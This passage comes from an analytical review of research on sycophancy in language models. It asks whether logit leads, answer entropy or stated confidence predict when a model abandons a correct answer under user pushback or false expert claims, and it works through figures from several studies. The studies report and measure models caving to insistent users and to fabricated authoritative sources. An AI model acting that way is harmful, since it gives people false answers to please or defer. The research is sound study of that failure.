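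In some of their models, even the correct answer received a boost. They estimated that the proposed number gained 7 to 36 nats (a nat is a unit of natural logarithm, on the same scale as a logit), while the correct answer changed by −0.3 to 6.3 nats. Part of the effect seems to extend to nearby numbers, which often include the correct answer. T can therefore be positive or negative, depending on the model and on how closely the false answer resembles the correct one.

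### A shift in every logit

S has another weakness because it uses a single logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them changes no probability. Suppose a longer prompt adds 5 to every logit, which raises Canberra from 12 to 17 and Sydney from 9 to 14. The model still answers Canberra with 95% probability. But S is now 5, which is greater than I, so the rule wrongly predicts that the model will cave.

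*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns of the same problem in experiments that alter a network's internal state. A single answer's logit can reflect changes that affect many answers at once, but taking the difference between two logits removes any change that affects both equally. We can apply this here by measuring S − T, the change in the false answer's logit relative to the true answer's. The corrected rule then predicts caving when S − T > I. This is the same condition for caving derived above, so the rule is always right but adds no information.

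Comparing S between models is also risky, because their logits can be on different scales, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out. An S of 6 in one model may represent a weaker push than an S of 3 in another.

### What the fitted lines imply

Zhang and Chen's support vector machine could fit any straight line, not just S = I, and it fitted a different one for each model. The equations are misprinted. Qwen's appears as "S = 1.570, I - 1.525", which is most naturally read as S = 1.570·I − 1.525, with a slope followed by an intercept. Zhang and Chen's description supports this reading, since they call Qwen's boundary steep and refer to InternLM's −7.036 as a "large negative intercept".

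The last column of this table gives the value of S at which each model should switch from holding to caving when the truth starts with a lead of 5. These values follow from the equations but are not in the paper.

| Model | Fitted boundary | Accuracy | S needed at I = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | S = 1.570·I − 1.525 | 86.0% | 6.3 |
| InternLM3-8B | S = 0.870·I − 7.036 | 89.9% | −2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | S = 1.156·I − 2.179 | 72.6% | 3.6 |

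If the answer depended only on whether S > I, every entry in the last column would be 5. By the algebra above, the gap between each entry and 5 is an estimate of T near the boundary. The estimates are about +1.3 for Qwen, −7.7 for InternLM and −1.4 for Llama.

InternLM's large negative intercept implies that even weak social signals can override the model's knowledge, although Zhang and Chen say it suggests a robust "safety zone" in which such signals fail. At I = 5, the line predicts caving even if the pressure leaves the false answer's logit unchanged or lowers it by 2. The pressure has to raise that logit (S > 0) only when I is greater than about 8.1. This would fit Zhang and Chen's earlier statement that InternLM was highly susceptible to both kinds of pressure. But it is hard to reconcile with the model's near-zero compliance at confidence margins above 0.6, since a lead of as little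 as 1.4 can produce such a margin.

These results would be consistent with each other if the pressured prompts lowered all of InternLM's logits by about 7. S would then usually be negative and the boundary would sit about 7 lower, but the model's answers would stay the same. We could then infer nothing about safety or susceptibility from the intercept. Zhang and Chen do not report T, so this is a guess, but anyone with the three models could check it by plotting S − T instead of S.

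The accuracies are hard to judge because the paper does not give the base rates. Llama's 72.6% would mean very little if the model had done the same thing in 70% of cases.

The paper also reports no test on held-out questions or new objections. Held-out questions of the same kind would probably change the result little, because a straight line has only a slope and an intercept to fit. Differently worded objections might change it more.

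### What the account gets right

The criticisms concern the claim of determinism and leave much of the account intact. Zhang and Chen identified sensible variables, one of which, I, can be measured before the user says anything. All three boundaries slope upwards, so an answer with a larger lead takes more pressure to overturn. They also found that aggressive wording consistently produced a larger S than mild wording. The algebra doesn't require this, since the logits could have shifted erratically from one question to the next.

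That orderliness could make forecasting possible. A researcher could apply a particular objection to a few hundred questions, record S − T each time, and use the average as an estimate for questions the model had not yet seen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that S − T for "No, I'm sure it's Sydney" and similar objections follows a bell curve with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The model would then have a 69% chance of abandoning an answer with a lead of 3 and a 2% chance of abandoning one with a lead of 8. The quality of the forecast would depend on how widely S − T varied. Zhang and Chen did not try this. The closest they came was their confidence curves, which use only information from the neutral prompt and worked much better for InternLM than for Qwen.

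Kawada and Kellis come closer to a forecast. They also begin with an equation that is true by definition: the final log-odds between two answers are the original log-odds plus a shift. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, so a change common to all logits cannot affect them.) They say openly that this is an identity. They then add a claim that could have turned out to be false, which is that the shift has a regular form:

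final log-odds = w × (original log-odds) + boost

The boost is added to the answer that the user or tool proposes. The weight w is how much of the model's original preference remains. A model that combined the evidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, would have a w of 1. For statements by a user, w ranged from 0.30 in Qwen3-4B to 0.85 in Llama 3.3 70B, and it was lower for the output of a tool. If the correct answer starts with a lead of 5 over the user's suggestion, that lead shrinks to 1.5 in the Qwen model and about 4.3 in the Llama model. A boost larger than the remaining lead makes the model favor the user's suggestion.

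Kawada and Kellis measured the original log-odds before showing the model any suggestion. Models were much more likely to accept a wrong number that they already partly favoured. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common mistake in 65% of trials and other comparable wrong numbers in 6%. Kawada and Kellis also tested their formula on wrong numbers close to the truth, a type of error they had left out when fitting it. They used the formula to predict how reliable an adviser would have to be for consulting it to improve a model's accuracy. In six of nine models, the prediction was within 0.06 of the value they then measured directly.

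Most of these results don't show caving, because the suggestion usually reinforced an error rather than overturning a correct answer. Kawada and Kellis concentrated on problems that the models solved only some of the time, and on at least 77% of the eligible problems, a model was already more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the correct one before the user suggested anything. A forecaster would also need to know which wrong answer the user was going to propose, and a user who only asks "Are you sure?" doesn't propose one.

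### Measuring the shift in probabilities

In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, published two years before Zhang and Chen's paper, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) proposed measures that avoid raw logits. Their persuasion score measures how much a piece of text changes the model's probabilities for the answers to a question. For each possible answer, they multiply its probability with the text by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to its probability without the text, then add up the results. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

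In the Canberra example, the user's insistence moved the probabilities from 95% and 5% to 27% and 73%. The persuasion score is

0.27 × ln(0.27/0.95) + 0.73 × ln(0.73/0.05) ≈ 1.6 nats

or 1.66 nats without the rounding. (In Du and colleagues' formal definition, the probabilities "without" the text are an average over many possible texts, which would change the figure but not the principle.) A score of zero means that the text had no effect. Adding 5 to every logit would leave the score unchanged, because it would leave the probabilities unchanged.

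A question's susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over all the texts that might precede it. It measures how easily the model's answer to the question changes in general. The score is the mutual information between the text and the answer, or how much knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the answer.

Neither score shows which way the answer moved. If a model starts out evenly divided between two answers, a text that makes it 95% sure of the true answer gets the same persuasion score as one that makes it 95% sure of the false answer. S, by contrast, refers to a particular false answer. Computing either S or a persuasion score requires the model to process the text first.

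Du and colleagues tested the scores on six Pythia base models of different sizes. They used 122 types of fact, such as a country's official language, and asked about both real and invented people and places. For each type they wrote 600 short statements to place before the questions. Statements were nearly always more persuasive when they mentioned the person or place in the question. Adding "Definitely" made a statement more persuasive for most yes–no questions, but rarely for open ones.

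The persuasion score was only loosely related to the model's answer. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, successful statements, meaning those that changed the answer to the one they asserted, had significantly higher scores than unsuccessful ones for 59% of fact types on open questions but only 34% on yes–no questions. Du and colleagues calculated the scores from the next token alone, which can mislead when two answers begin with the same token. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead calculated the score by sampling several complete answers and grouping them by meaning. They expected a model's answers to be harder to change for facts that change over time or that people dispute, because the training data will contain competing versions of them. Their results from three chat models supported this, with the false documents most persuasive about facts that hardly ever change.

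### What an outsider could know in advance

Susceptibility is a property of the question, so it may be possible to estimate it without testing the model under pressure. Du and colleagues found that familiar names were less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 fact types with open questions and 61 with yes–no questions. They also counted how often each name appeared near its answer in the training text, which is public for the Pythia models. Susceptibility was lower when the two appeared together more often, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Very common facts were rarely susceptible, while rare facts could be either susceptible or resistant.

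Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, found a similar effect in much newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only under certain conditions. Earlier studies had seemed to contradict each other, with models ignoring a false document about 47% of the time in one and following it about 96% of the time in another. Jeripity Venkata attributes this gap to document quality, since the first study swapped names in existing passages, which left inconsistencies that a model could detect, and the second used fluent passages written for the purpose.

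Whether the model has already answered also matters. Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and gave them a one-sentence false statement for each. When the statement came with the question, Claude adopted it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model had first given its own answer and the next message said that a new source disagreed, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. The second setup resembles pushback, but its rates count switches from any first answer, right or wrong, so they are not cave rates.

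Once the models had committed themselves, the subject's fame predicted whether they would adopt the false statement. Jeripity Venkata measured fame by the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. Each 2.7-fold increase in views reduced the odds of adopting the false statement by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. Llama 4 Maverick adopted it for 84.6% of the most obscure subjects and 53.8% of the most famous. Page views are public, so they can be used to forecast a model's response without access to its logits. The forecast is rough, however, because someone who knew only that a subject was famous would have had little better than even odds of guessing Llama's response.

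## Does a model's certainty before the challenge show whether it will give way?

Someone without access to a model's logits can still measure its certainty by asking it the same question many times before challenging its answer. Guo and colleagues built a test on this idea called MUSE (Measuring Uncertainty in Sycophancy Evaluation). They suspected that models often give way because they were unsure to begin with, and that earlier researchers had put too much blame on training that rewards agreement.

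### Asking the same question 100 times

Guo and colleagues used exam questions with ten answer options in four subjects: medical diagnosis, medical treatment, economics and business. They put each question to six open models 100 times at temperature 1. GPT-5.4 costs more to run, so they gave it only 300 questions per subject, 50 times each. They then calculated the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ p(a) × log₂ p(a)

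Here p(a) is the share of samples that chose option a, and the sum runs over all the options. If a model chooses A 50 times, B 25 times and C 25 times, H is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If it chooses A 99 times and B once, H is 0.08 bits. If it always chooses A, H is zero.

For the second stage, they cut each question to four options, the right one and three wrong ones picked at random. After the model chose, they sent a scripted message that offered a fifth option, also wrong, with the words "Consider this alternative option". The model then had to decide between the new option and its original answer. This is gentler than most pushback, because the user never says the first answer is wrong.

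The table shows how often each model switched in two of the four subjects.

| Model | Economics, H = 0 | Economics, H > 0 | Diagnosis, H = 0 | Diagnosis, H > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 13.5% | 40.9% | 37.1% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | 29.1% | 39.9% | 53.2% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 7.4% | 21.4% | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 20.0% | 60.6% | 48.9% | 67.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.6% | 12.4% | 10.4% | 14.8% |
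| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0% | 77.2% | 24.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5% | 21.9% | 16.6% | 18.1% |

Averaged over the models, uncertainty raised the switch rate by 27.5 percentage points in economics, 13.7 in business and 10.6 in each medical subject. In a few cases it made almost no difference. Olmo 3.1 switched on 4.9% of business questions when its samples had all agreed and on 4.6% when they had not. For treatment questions, the two rates were 10.9% and 11.0%. Olmo was one of the least certain models, and its samples disagreed on up to about 75% of questions.

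### Is yielding at zero entropy "pure sycophancy"?

Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to alignment training. They call all other switching "uncertainty-driven conformity", where conformity means yielding to a single user. The division is useful, but there are several reasons to doubt that all switching at zero entropy is sycophancy.

Identical samples do not prove certainty. If a model has a 3% chance of giving some other answer, 100 samples will still all agree about one time in twenty. So at the usual 95% level, 100 identical answers rule out only chances above about 3% of a different answer, and GPT-5.4's 50 samples rule out only those above about 6%. Like a confidence margin near 1, zero entropy also hides the size of the top answer's lead. Answers with logit leads of 5 and 10 over their only rival can both produce 100 identical samples.

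The way the options were cut may cause another problem. Suppose a model picks the same wrong option in all 100 samples. Its entropy is zero, but two times in three the random cut will remove that option, and the model will have to pick another. One time in nine, the user's suggestion will then be the removed option. If the model switches to it, it is returning to the answer it gave 100 times, but MUSE would record the switch as pure sycophancy. This assumes that the entropies come from the ten-option version of each question, as the paper's description suggests. If models are consistently wrong about diagnosis more often than about economics, this problem could partly explain why their average switch rate at zero entropy was 29.0% in diagnosis and 10.1% in economics.

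Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no base models, so they could not show that alignment training caused the switching. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) examined 741 checkpoints, or saved versions, from 30 open models at successive stages of training. They wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, then added a user's reply. In the base version of OLMo 3 7B, a contrary opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict by 54 percentage points more than a neutral remark did. Most of the 30 models already yielded before any post-training, which then moved the effect up or down by a median of 11 points. Because Huang and Cai supplied the first verdict, their result does not show how readily a base model drops an answer it would have chosen every time. Even so, the result makes it risky to call the switching that remains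 at zero entropy "alignment-induced".

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared 56 open models and found that instruction tuning (fine-tuning a base model to follow requests) could make small models easier to mislead but usually made large ones harder to mislead. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether models yield to a unanimous group and found that instruction tuning made every model less likely to do so.

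Finally, MUSE measures how often models switch answers, not how often they cave. The suggested option was always wrong, so no switch could be a correction, but moving from one wrong answer to another counted the same as giving up a correct one. The cave rates at zero entropy could therefore be higher or lower than the figures in the table.

### Plausible suggestions and expert sources

Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with suggestions of varying plausibility. They ranked the nine wrong options by how often the model had picked each one in the first stage, then had the user suggest either the most popular or the least popular. Models generally switched more often to the most popular option, whether entropy was zero or higher. When the model was certain, it switched to the least popular option about as often as to a random one, because models rarely pick more than a few of the ten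 options and most of the others are equally implausible to them.

The effect of plausibility at zero entropy is hard to interpret. Whenever a model's usual answer was wrong, that answer was also the most popular wrong option, and the researchers had held it back from the first round. A model that "yielded" to it may only have been giving its usual answer. Above zero entropy, the result fits Kawada and Kellis's finding that models readily accept wrong numbers they already partly favour. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the effect of the user's disagreement from that of the answer the user proposes, and found that for short factual questions the proposed answer accounts for almost all of the combined effect.

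To test the effect of expertise, Guo and colleagues compared the neutral message with "I believe the correct answer is..." and with a message saying that an attending physician or a panel of senior economists had reviewed the question and suggested the new option. The expert message generally produced the most switching, but its effect differed by model. It raised the switching rate at zero entropy for Mistral, Qwen and Olmo, but not for GPT-5.4. It also changed how steeply switching rose with uncertainty for GPT-5.4 and Olmo.

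These experts were third parties quoted by the user, which may explain why Wang, Li and colleagues found no effect when users claimed authority for themselves. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models on questions that each model had answered correctly. A false claim misled the models far more often when it came from a credible outside source than when it was presented as the user's belief. When the user and the source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer more often chose the source's. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found that a single note from a "verified source" overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. A user who pastes in a false search result may therefore mislead a model more often than one who insists on a false claim.

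### Wanting to be right and wanting to fit in

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named two motives for going along with others. Informational influence is when people take others' opinions as evidence, and normative influence is when they want to win approval or avoid conflict and may privately disagree. Zhang and Chen start from this distinction. Guo and colleagues suggest that switching driven by uncertainty resembles informational influence, and that switching at zero entropy resembles normative influence.

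Privacy can help separate the two explanations, because someone who agrees only to please should stop when nobody is watching. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases, which counts against the idea that models yield to please the person they are talking to. Training for approval could still have created a habit of agreement that operates regardless of the audience. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title and criticizes many earlier studies for counting changed answers without varying publicity, evaluation or the prospect of a continuing relationship, the conditions that strengthen normative influence in people.

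In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), Zhong and colleagues tried to separate the two influences by measuring how much weight models give each piece of evidence. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a private clue and the opinions of one to three advisers. In a medical task, for example, vomiting pointed to appendicitis with 66.7% accuracy, and each adviser was equally accurate. Someone applying Bayes' rule would give every item a weight of 1, whatever its source.

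| Task | Accuracy of each item | Weight on private clue | Weight on human advisers | Weight on AI advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Models gave advisers too much weight only in the legal task, where the evidence was weakest. When the clue and the adviser supported opposite answers equally strongly, models followed the adviser 60% of the time in the legal task and 39% in the investment task. Zhong and colleagues conclude that high uncertainty makes models rely on the crowd in a way that resembles normative influence.

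This is weak evidence for a social motive. Each level of uncertainty had its own scenario, so the difference may come from the change between law and investment rather than from uncertainty. The overweighting is also small in practice. The weights apply to log-odds, so a weight of 1.55 on one adviser who is right 55% of the time gives a confidence of about 58%. A model that rounded 55% up to 60% would appear to give the adviser a weight of 2. The models also treated human and AI advisers alike, which would be odd if they were seeking human approval. Finally, the models had not yet given an answer for anyone to dispute.

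### Advice with a stated accuracy

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London (2025) studied what happens after a model has already answered. They asked models for the latitude of a city and gave two options. In the next message, they reported another language model's answer and its accuracy, and invited the first model to reconsider. A version of the work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

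They varied three things. The first answer was either visible in the conversation or replaced by "xx". The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. The adviser's stated accuracy was one of six values from 50% to 100%. This makes 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 conditions, and the main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in each.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. With opposing advice, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Some of the changes in the hidden condition happened because the model was in effect answering the question again, but seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although it provided no new information. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own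 Responses* (2026) reports a similar bias in six open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical ones from a user.

Because the adviser's accuracy was stated, Kumaran and colleagues could calculate how much a perfect reasoner would change its mind. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says A. If B is correct, the adviser had a 30% chance of saying A. If A is correct, the adviser had a 70% chance of saying it. Bayes' rule gives

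P(B is correct, given the advice) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The ideal reasoner loses some confidence but keeps B. With two options, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

Gemma reacted much more strongly. With the answer hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the ideal amount. In the example, its confidence would fall by 43 points instead of 17, to about 37%, and it would switch to A. With the answer visible, the ratio was 2.0 after subtracting the boost from seeing the answer. The advice would then lower its confidence by 34 points and the boost would raise it by 21, to about 67%, so it would keep B. This is close to the ideal confidence only because the boost would nearly offset the overreaction to the advice.

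Supporting advice moved Gemma by only 1.095 times the ideal amount. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this asymmetry doesn't fit simple sycophancy, which should make models overreact to supporting advice as well as opposing advice. They propose instead that models are oversensitive to contradiction and biased towards their own earlier answers when those answers are visible.

### How sharp is the threshold?

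Kumaran and colleagues also plotted how often Gemma changed its mind against its initial confidence, using opposing advice and hidden answers. The best fit was an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

P(change) = a / (1 + e^(−b(x − c)))

where x is the initial confidence, a is the highest possible rate of change, b is the slope (negative here, because the rate falls as confidence rises) and c is the midpoint. The curve explained 96% of the variation between groups of questions with similar confidence, against 69% for a straight line.

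Gemma changed its mind half the time when its confidence was 0.77 and the adviser was 50% accurate. This threshold rose to 0.92 for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 0.96 for one with 70%. The ideal thresholds are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. On a two-option question, advice that is right half the time provides no information, so it should not change anyone's answer.

Kumaran and colleagues describe the drop as cliff-like, but the outcome is uncertain over a wide range of confidence. The fitted slopes ranged from −11.8 to −18.5. With a slope of −15, a midpoint of 0.92 and a maximum rate of 1, the formula gives an 82% chance that the model changes its answer at a confidence of 0.82 and a 23% chance at a confidence of 1. Even someone who knew the exact curve would fairly often mispredict whether the model would change an answer near the threshold.

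The thresholds also give a reason to doubt that zero entropy shows certainty. Gemma's raw probabilities were too extreme, so Kumaran and colleagues divided its logits by 3.3 before calculating confidence, which made the confidence match the model's accuracy better. A corrected confidence of 0.92 corresponds to a raw probability of about 0.9997, at which a model would almost always give 100 identical answers. MUSE would class that model as absolutely certain, but if the correction is accurate, answers like this are wrong about 8% of the time. Some yielding at zero entropy may therefore be reasonable, because the model repeats its answer more consistently than its knowledge justifies.

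The experiment differs from an argument with a user. The adviser was fictitious, and the researchers made up its accuracy and chose its answer to suit each condition. Advice labelled 70% accurate therefore opposed the model every time and was wrong whenever the model had been right, about three-quarters of the time. Nobody insisted or expressed displeasure. Ordinary chatbots can see their earlier answers, so the lower rates from the visible condition are more relevant. GPT-4o also showed both biases, but DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model did not follow the advice at all.

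Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma's answers on factual questions, using Gemma's initial confidence, the direction and stated accuracy of the advice, and whether it could see its first answer. They then used the same statistical model, without refitting, to predict Gemma's confidence and changes of mind on school mathematics problems, and the predictions were close. All the inputs are available before Gemma responds to the advice, although real users seldom state how accurate their advice is.

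### Sycophancy as a departure from Bayes' rule

If following good advice is rational, a measure of sycophancy should count only deference beyond what the advice warrants. In *BASIL* (2025), Atwell, Heydari and colleagues asked models for the probability of an outcome given some evidence alone, then with a named third party's opinion added, and then with the user's opinion in its place. The difference between the last two conditions measures the effect of the speaker being the user. Attributing the opinion to the user rather than the third party raised the odds of the user's preferred outcome by 7% to 8% in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, and roughly tripled them in the smallest Llama 3.2 model.

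Atwell and colleagues also asked each model for its prior probability and for how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. From these estimates they calculated what the model should have concluded. The user's opinion usually increased the error when the model had already overreacted to the evidence. When the model had underreacted, the opinion reduced the error, so a model can be sycophantic and still move closer to the Bayesian answer. But the calculation gives the user's opinion no weight as evidence, which is fair if the opinion is an idle guess but not if it is a doctor's view of a patient.

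Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, avoided the problem by choosing claims on which a user was unlikely to have new information and filtering out prompts that contained evidence. They wrote prompts that leaned towards or against each of 349 claims, and had other models estimate how strongly each prompt and each reply supported the claim. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply estimates against the prompt estimates, in log-odds. Among current flagship models it ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. At 28, when a user's apparent belief moves from 20% to 80%, an otherwise neutral reply moves from about 40% to 60%. When the user assigned a task that assumed the claim instead of discussing it, every model's score rose, and Fable 5 reached 19. The score includes shifts in tone and emphasis that don't change the answer, so it can't be converted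 into a rate of how often a model gives way.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that sycophancy is ordinary belief updating that relies too heavily on what the user says. In their experiments, models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and a credible source's in 27%, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Half of these suggestions were correct, so Opus also missed some corrections by resisting them. When the researchers zeroed 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy in each of two small open models, the models also became less willing to accept reliable corrections. Kumar and Chopra could suppress deference to sources with much less effect on agreement with users, and vice versa, so the two behaviours seem to overlap only partly.

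All these researchers use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging a model's response. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad say explicitly that it does not describe how models behave, and Gemma's ratio of 2.58 shows how far a model can depart from it. Forecasting a model's answer requires measuring how that particular model departs from the rule.

### From groups of questions to single answers

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested certainty in newer models, with a control that MUSE lacked. They sampled each model's verdict on each of 240 short moral stories 21 times, then replayed the conversation with and without a line of pressure and subtracted the switch rate without pressure from the rate with it. In ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, a fairly confident contrary opinion raised the switch rate by about 40 percentage points more on stories where at least four of the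 21 verdicts had differed from the rest than on stories where all 21 agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the increases were 92 and 17.5 points respectively. The pressure did not move Claude Opus 5 at any level of certainty. Huang and Zhang did not treat the consensus verdicts that come with the stories as the truth, so these figures again measure switching rather than error.

Most stories were ones on which the model never wavered, between 175 and 223 of the 240. In the three models that moved most, these stories still accounted for about half of the total effect. (Huang and Zhang point out that 21 identical verdicts are compatible with a minority probability of up to 13%.)

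The same thing happened in MUSE, even where entropy mattered most. We can calculate from Guo and colleagues' published rates that Llama's samples disagreed on only about 35 of the 844 economics questions. Llama switched its answer on about 27 of those and on about 57 of the other 809. Flagging every uncertain question as a likely switch would be correct about 77% of the time but would miss two-thirds of the switches. For GPT-5.4, the same method would catch about 30% of the switches, and nearly four out of five flags would be false alarms.

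Certainty therefore predicts how often many models give way, but it is a weaker guide to whether a single answer will change. It is measured before the challenge, and the outcome also depends on how strongly the challenge affects that answer. Two answers with zero entropy can differ in ways that repeated sampling doesn't reveal. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found that models tend to keep an answer when they can check the user's claim, and tend to follow the user when checking takes a lot of work and they have no verified answer of their own. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pressure by redoing the calculation, and it abandoned wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any working, and when the user gave a contrary opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

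Llama's 77% also does not show whether its switches on uncertain questions are systematic or random. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the challenge as many times as they repeated the question.

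## How much does the outcome change with wording, model and arithmetic?

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) kept the question fixed and varied the challenge. They asked Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B short-answer quiz questions from TriviaQA, then challenged each answer in four separate conversations. One challenge expressed only doubt ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). In the others, the user claimed to be an expert, said that the answer was upsetting, or reported that everyone else had called it wrong. Both models used greedy decoding, so sampling cannot have caused any difference.

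Qwen and Llama caved at almost the same rate overall (41.8% and 43.1%). But Qwen caved most often after bare doubt (49.7%, compared with 37.8% for Llama), and Llama caved most often after the emotional appeal (52.4%, compared with 37.7% for Qwen).

### Five wordings for each objection

In a larger follow-up, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), Aamir and Bin Adil tested eight models on up to 568 questions. They wrote five wordings of each kind of challenge, in case the first result depended on four particular sentences. (Their main purpose in both studies was to look for signs of caving in the models' internal activations.)

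The comparison between emotional appeals and bare doubt counts the questions on which a model caved after one but not the other. Qwen 7B, for example, caved on 15 questions only after the emotional appeal and on 49 only after bare doubt, which gives an odds ratio of 15/49, or 0.31. A ratio below 1 means bare doubt made the model cave more often. Questions with the same outcome both times don't affect the ratio.

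| Model | Caved only after emotional appeal | Caved only after bare doubt | Odds ratio | Cave rate, all challenges | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 11 | 11 | 1.00 | 17.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 15 | 37 | 0.41 | 31.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 28 | 35 | 0.80 | 23.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15 | 49 | 0.31 | 18.3% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 10 | 33 | 0.30 | 15.1% | 22.9% |
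| Llama 3.2 1B | 30 | 35 | 0.86 | 34.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51 | 29 | 1.76 | 44.2% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 19 | 2.37 | 31.9% | 33.3% |

The ratios for Qwen 1.5B, 7B and 14B and for Llama 8B remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, so the two families seem to respond to different kinds of pressure. The evidence for Llama is weaker than three independent models would provide, because Meta made the 1B and 3B models by cutting down the 8B model and training them to imitate larger ones.

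Llama 1B had shown the largest effect in the first study, with an odds ratio of 4.0. With varied wordings, the ratio was 0.86, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the earlier result depended on the single sentence used for each type. But the questions had also changed. When they reran Qwen 1.5B on the original questions with the original sentences, it caved at almost the same rate as before (42.2%), but on the larger set with five wordings its rate was 31.0%. The new wordings may have been weaker, or the new questions may have been easier for the model.

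We can't separate these explanations because each question received only one of the five wordings for each kind of challenge. We know that an average can depend on the wording, but not how often a model would keep an answer after "Are you certain about that?" and change the same answer after "That doesn't sound right to me."

The kind of challenge made no difference on most questions. Qwen 7B had the same outcome after bare doubt and after the emotional appeal on 261 of 325 questions, or 80%. This agreement is not a good basis for a forecast, because always predicting that Qwen 7B would keep its answer would have been right about 82% of the time across all the challenges.

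*Analysis of Sycophancy Across Questioning Styles* (Alonso Cancela, 2026) found that results also depended on the model among larger systems. Unsupported appeals to consensus or authority made Qwen3 32B and DeepSeek V4 Flash less truthful, while fluent but empty arguments often led them back to the right answer. Llama 3.3 70B withstood a single biased prompt much better. A language model scored all the answers, and Alonso Cancela did not check its scores against human scores.

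Aamir and Bin Adil predicted that models of every size would abandon a larger share of their right answers than they corrected of their wrong ones. Their prediction failed for the models with 7 billion or more parameters, and they infer that asking such a model to double-check has roughly no net effect on accuracy. But equal rates leave accuracy unchanged only if the model is right half the time. Qwen 7B answered about 60% of the questions correctly, so at the rates in the table it would lose about 11 percentage points of accuracy and regain about 8. The correction rates are also less certain because they come from only 120 to 224 conversations per model.

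### From below 1% to above 90%

The choice of model can matter far more than the choice of words. The PARROT benchmark, in which a supposed expert's false claim accompanies the question, covers 22 models and 13 subjects. Çelebi and colleagues report how often each model gave the expert's answer across all questions. Their counts of right and wrong answers also allow us to calculate cave rates:

| Model | Correct without the claim | Cave rate |
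|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 4% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 91% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 14% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 74% | 24% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 81% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44% | 93% |

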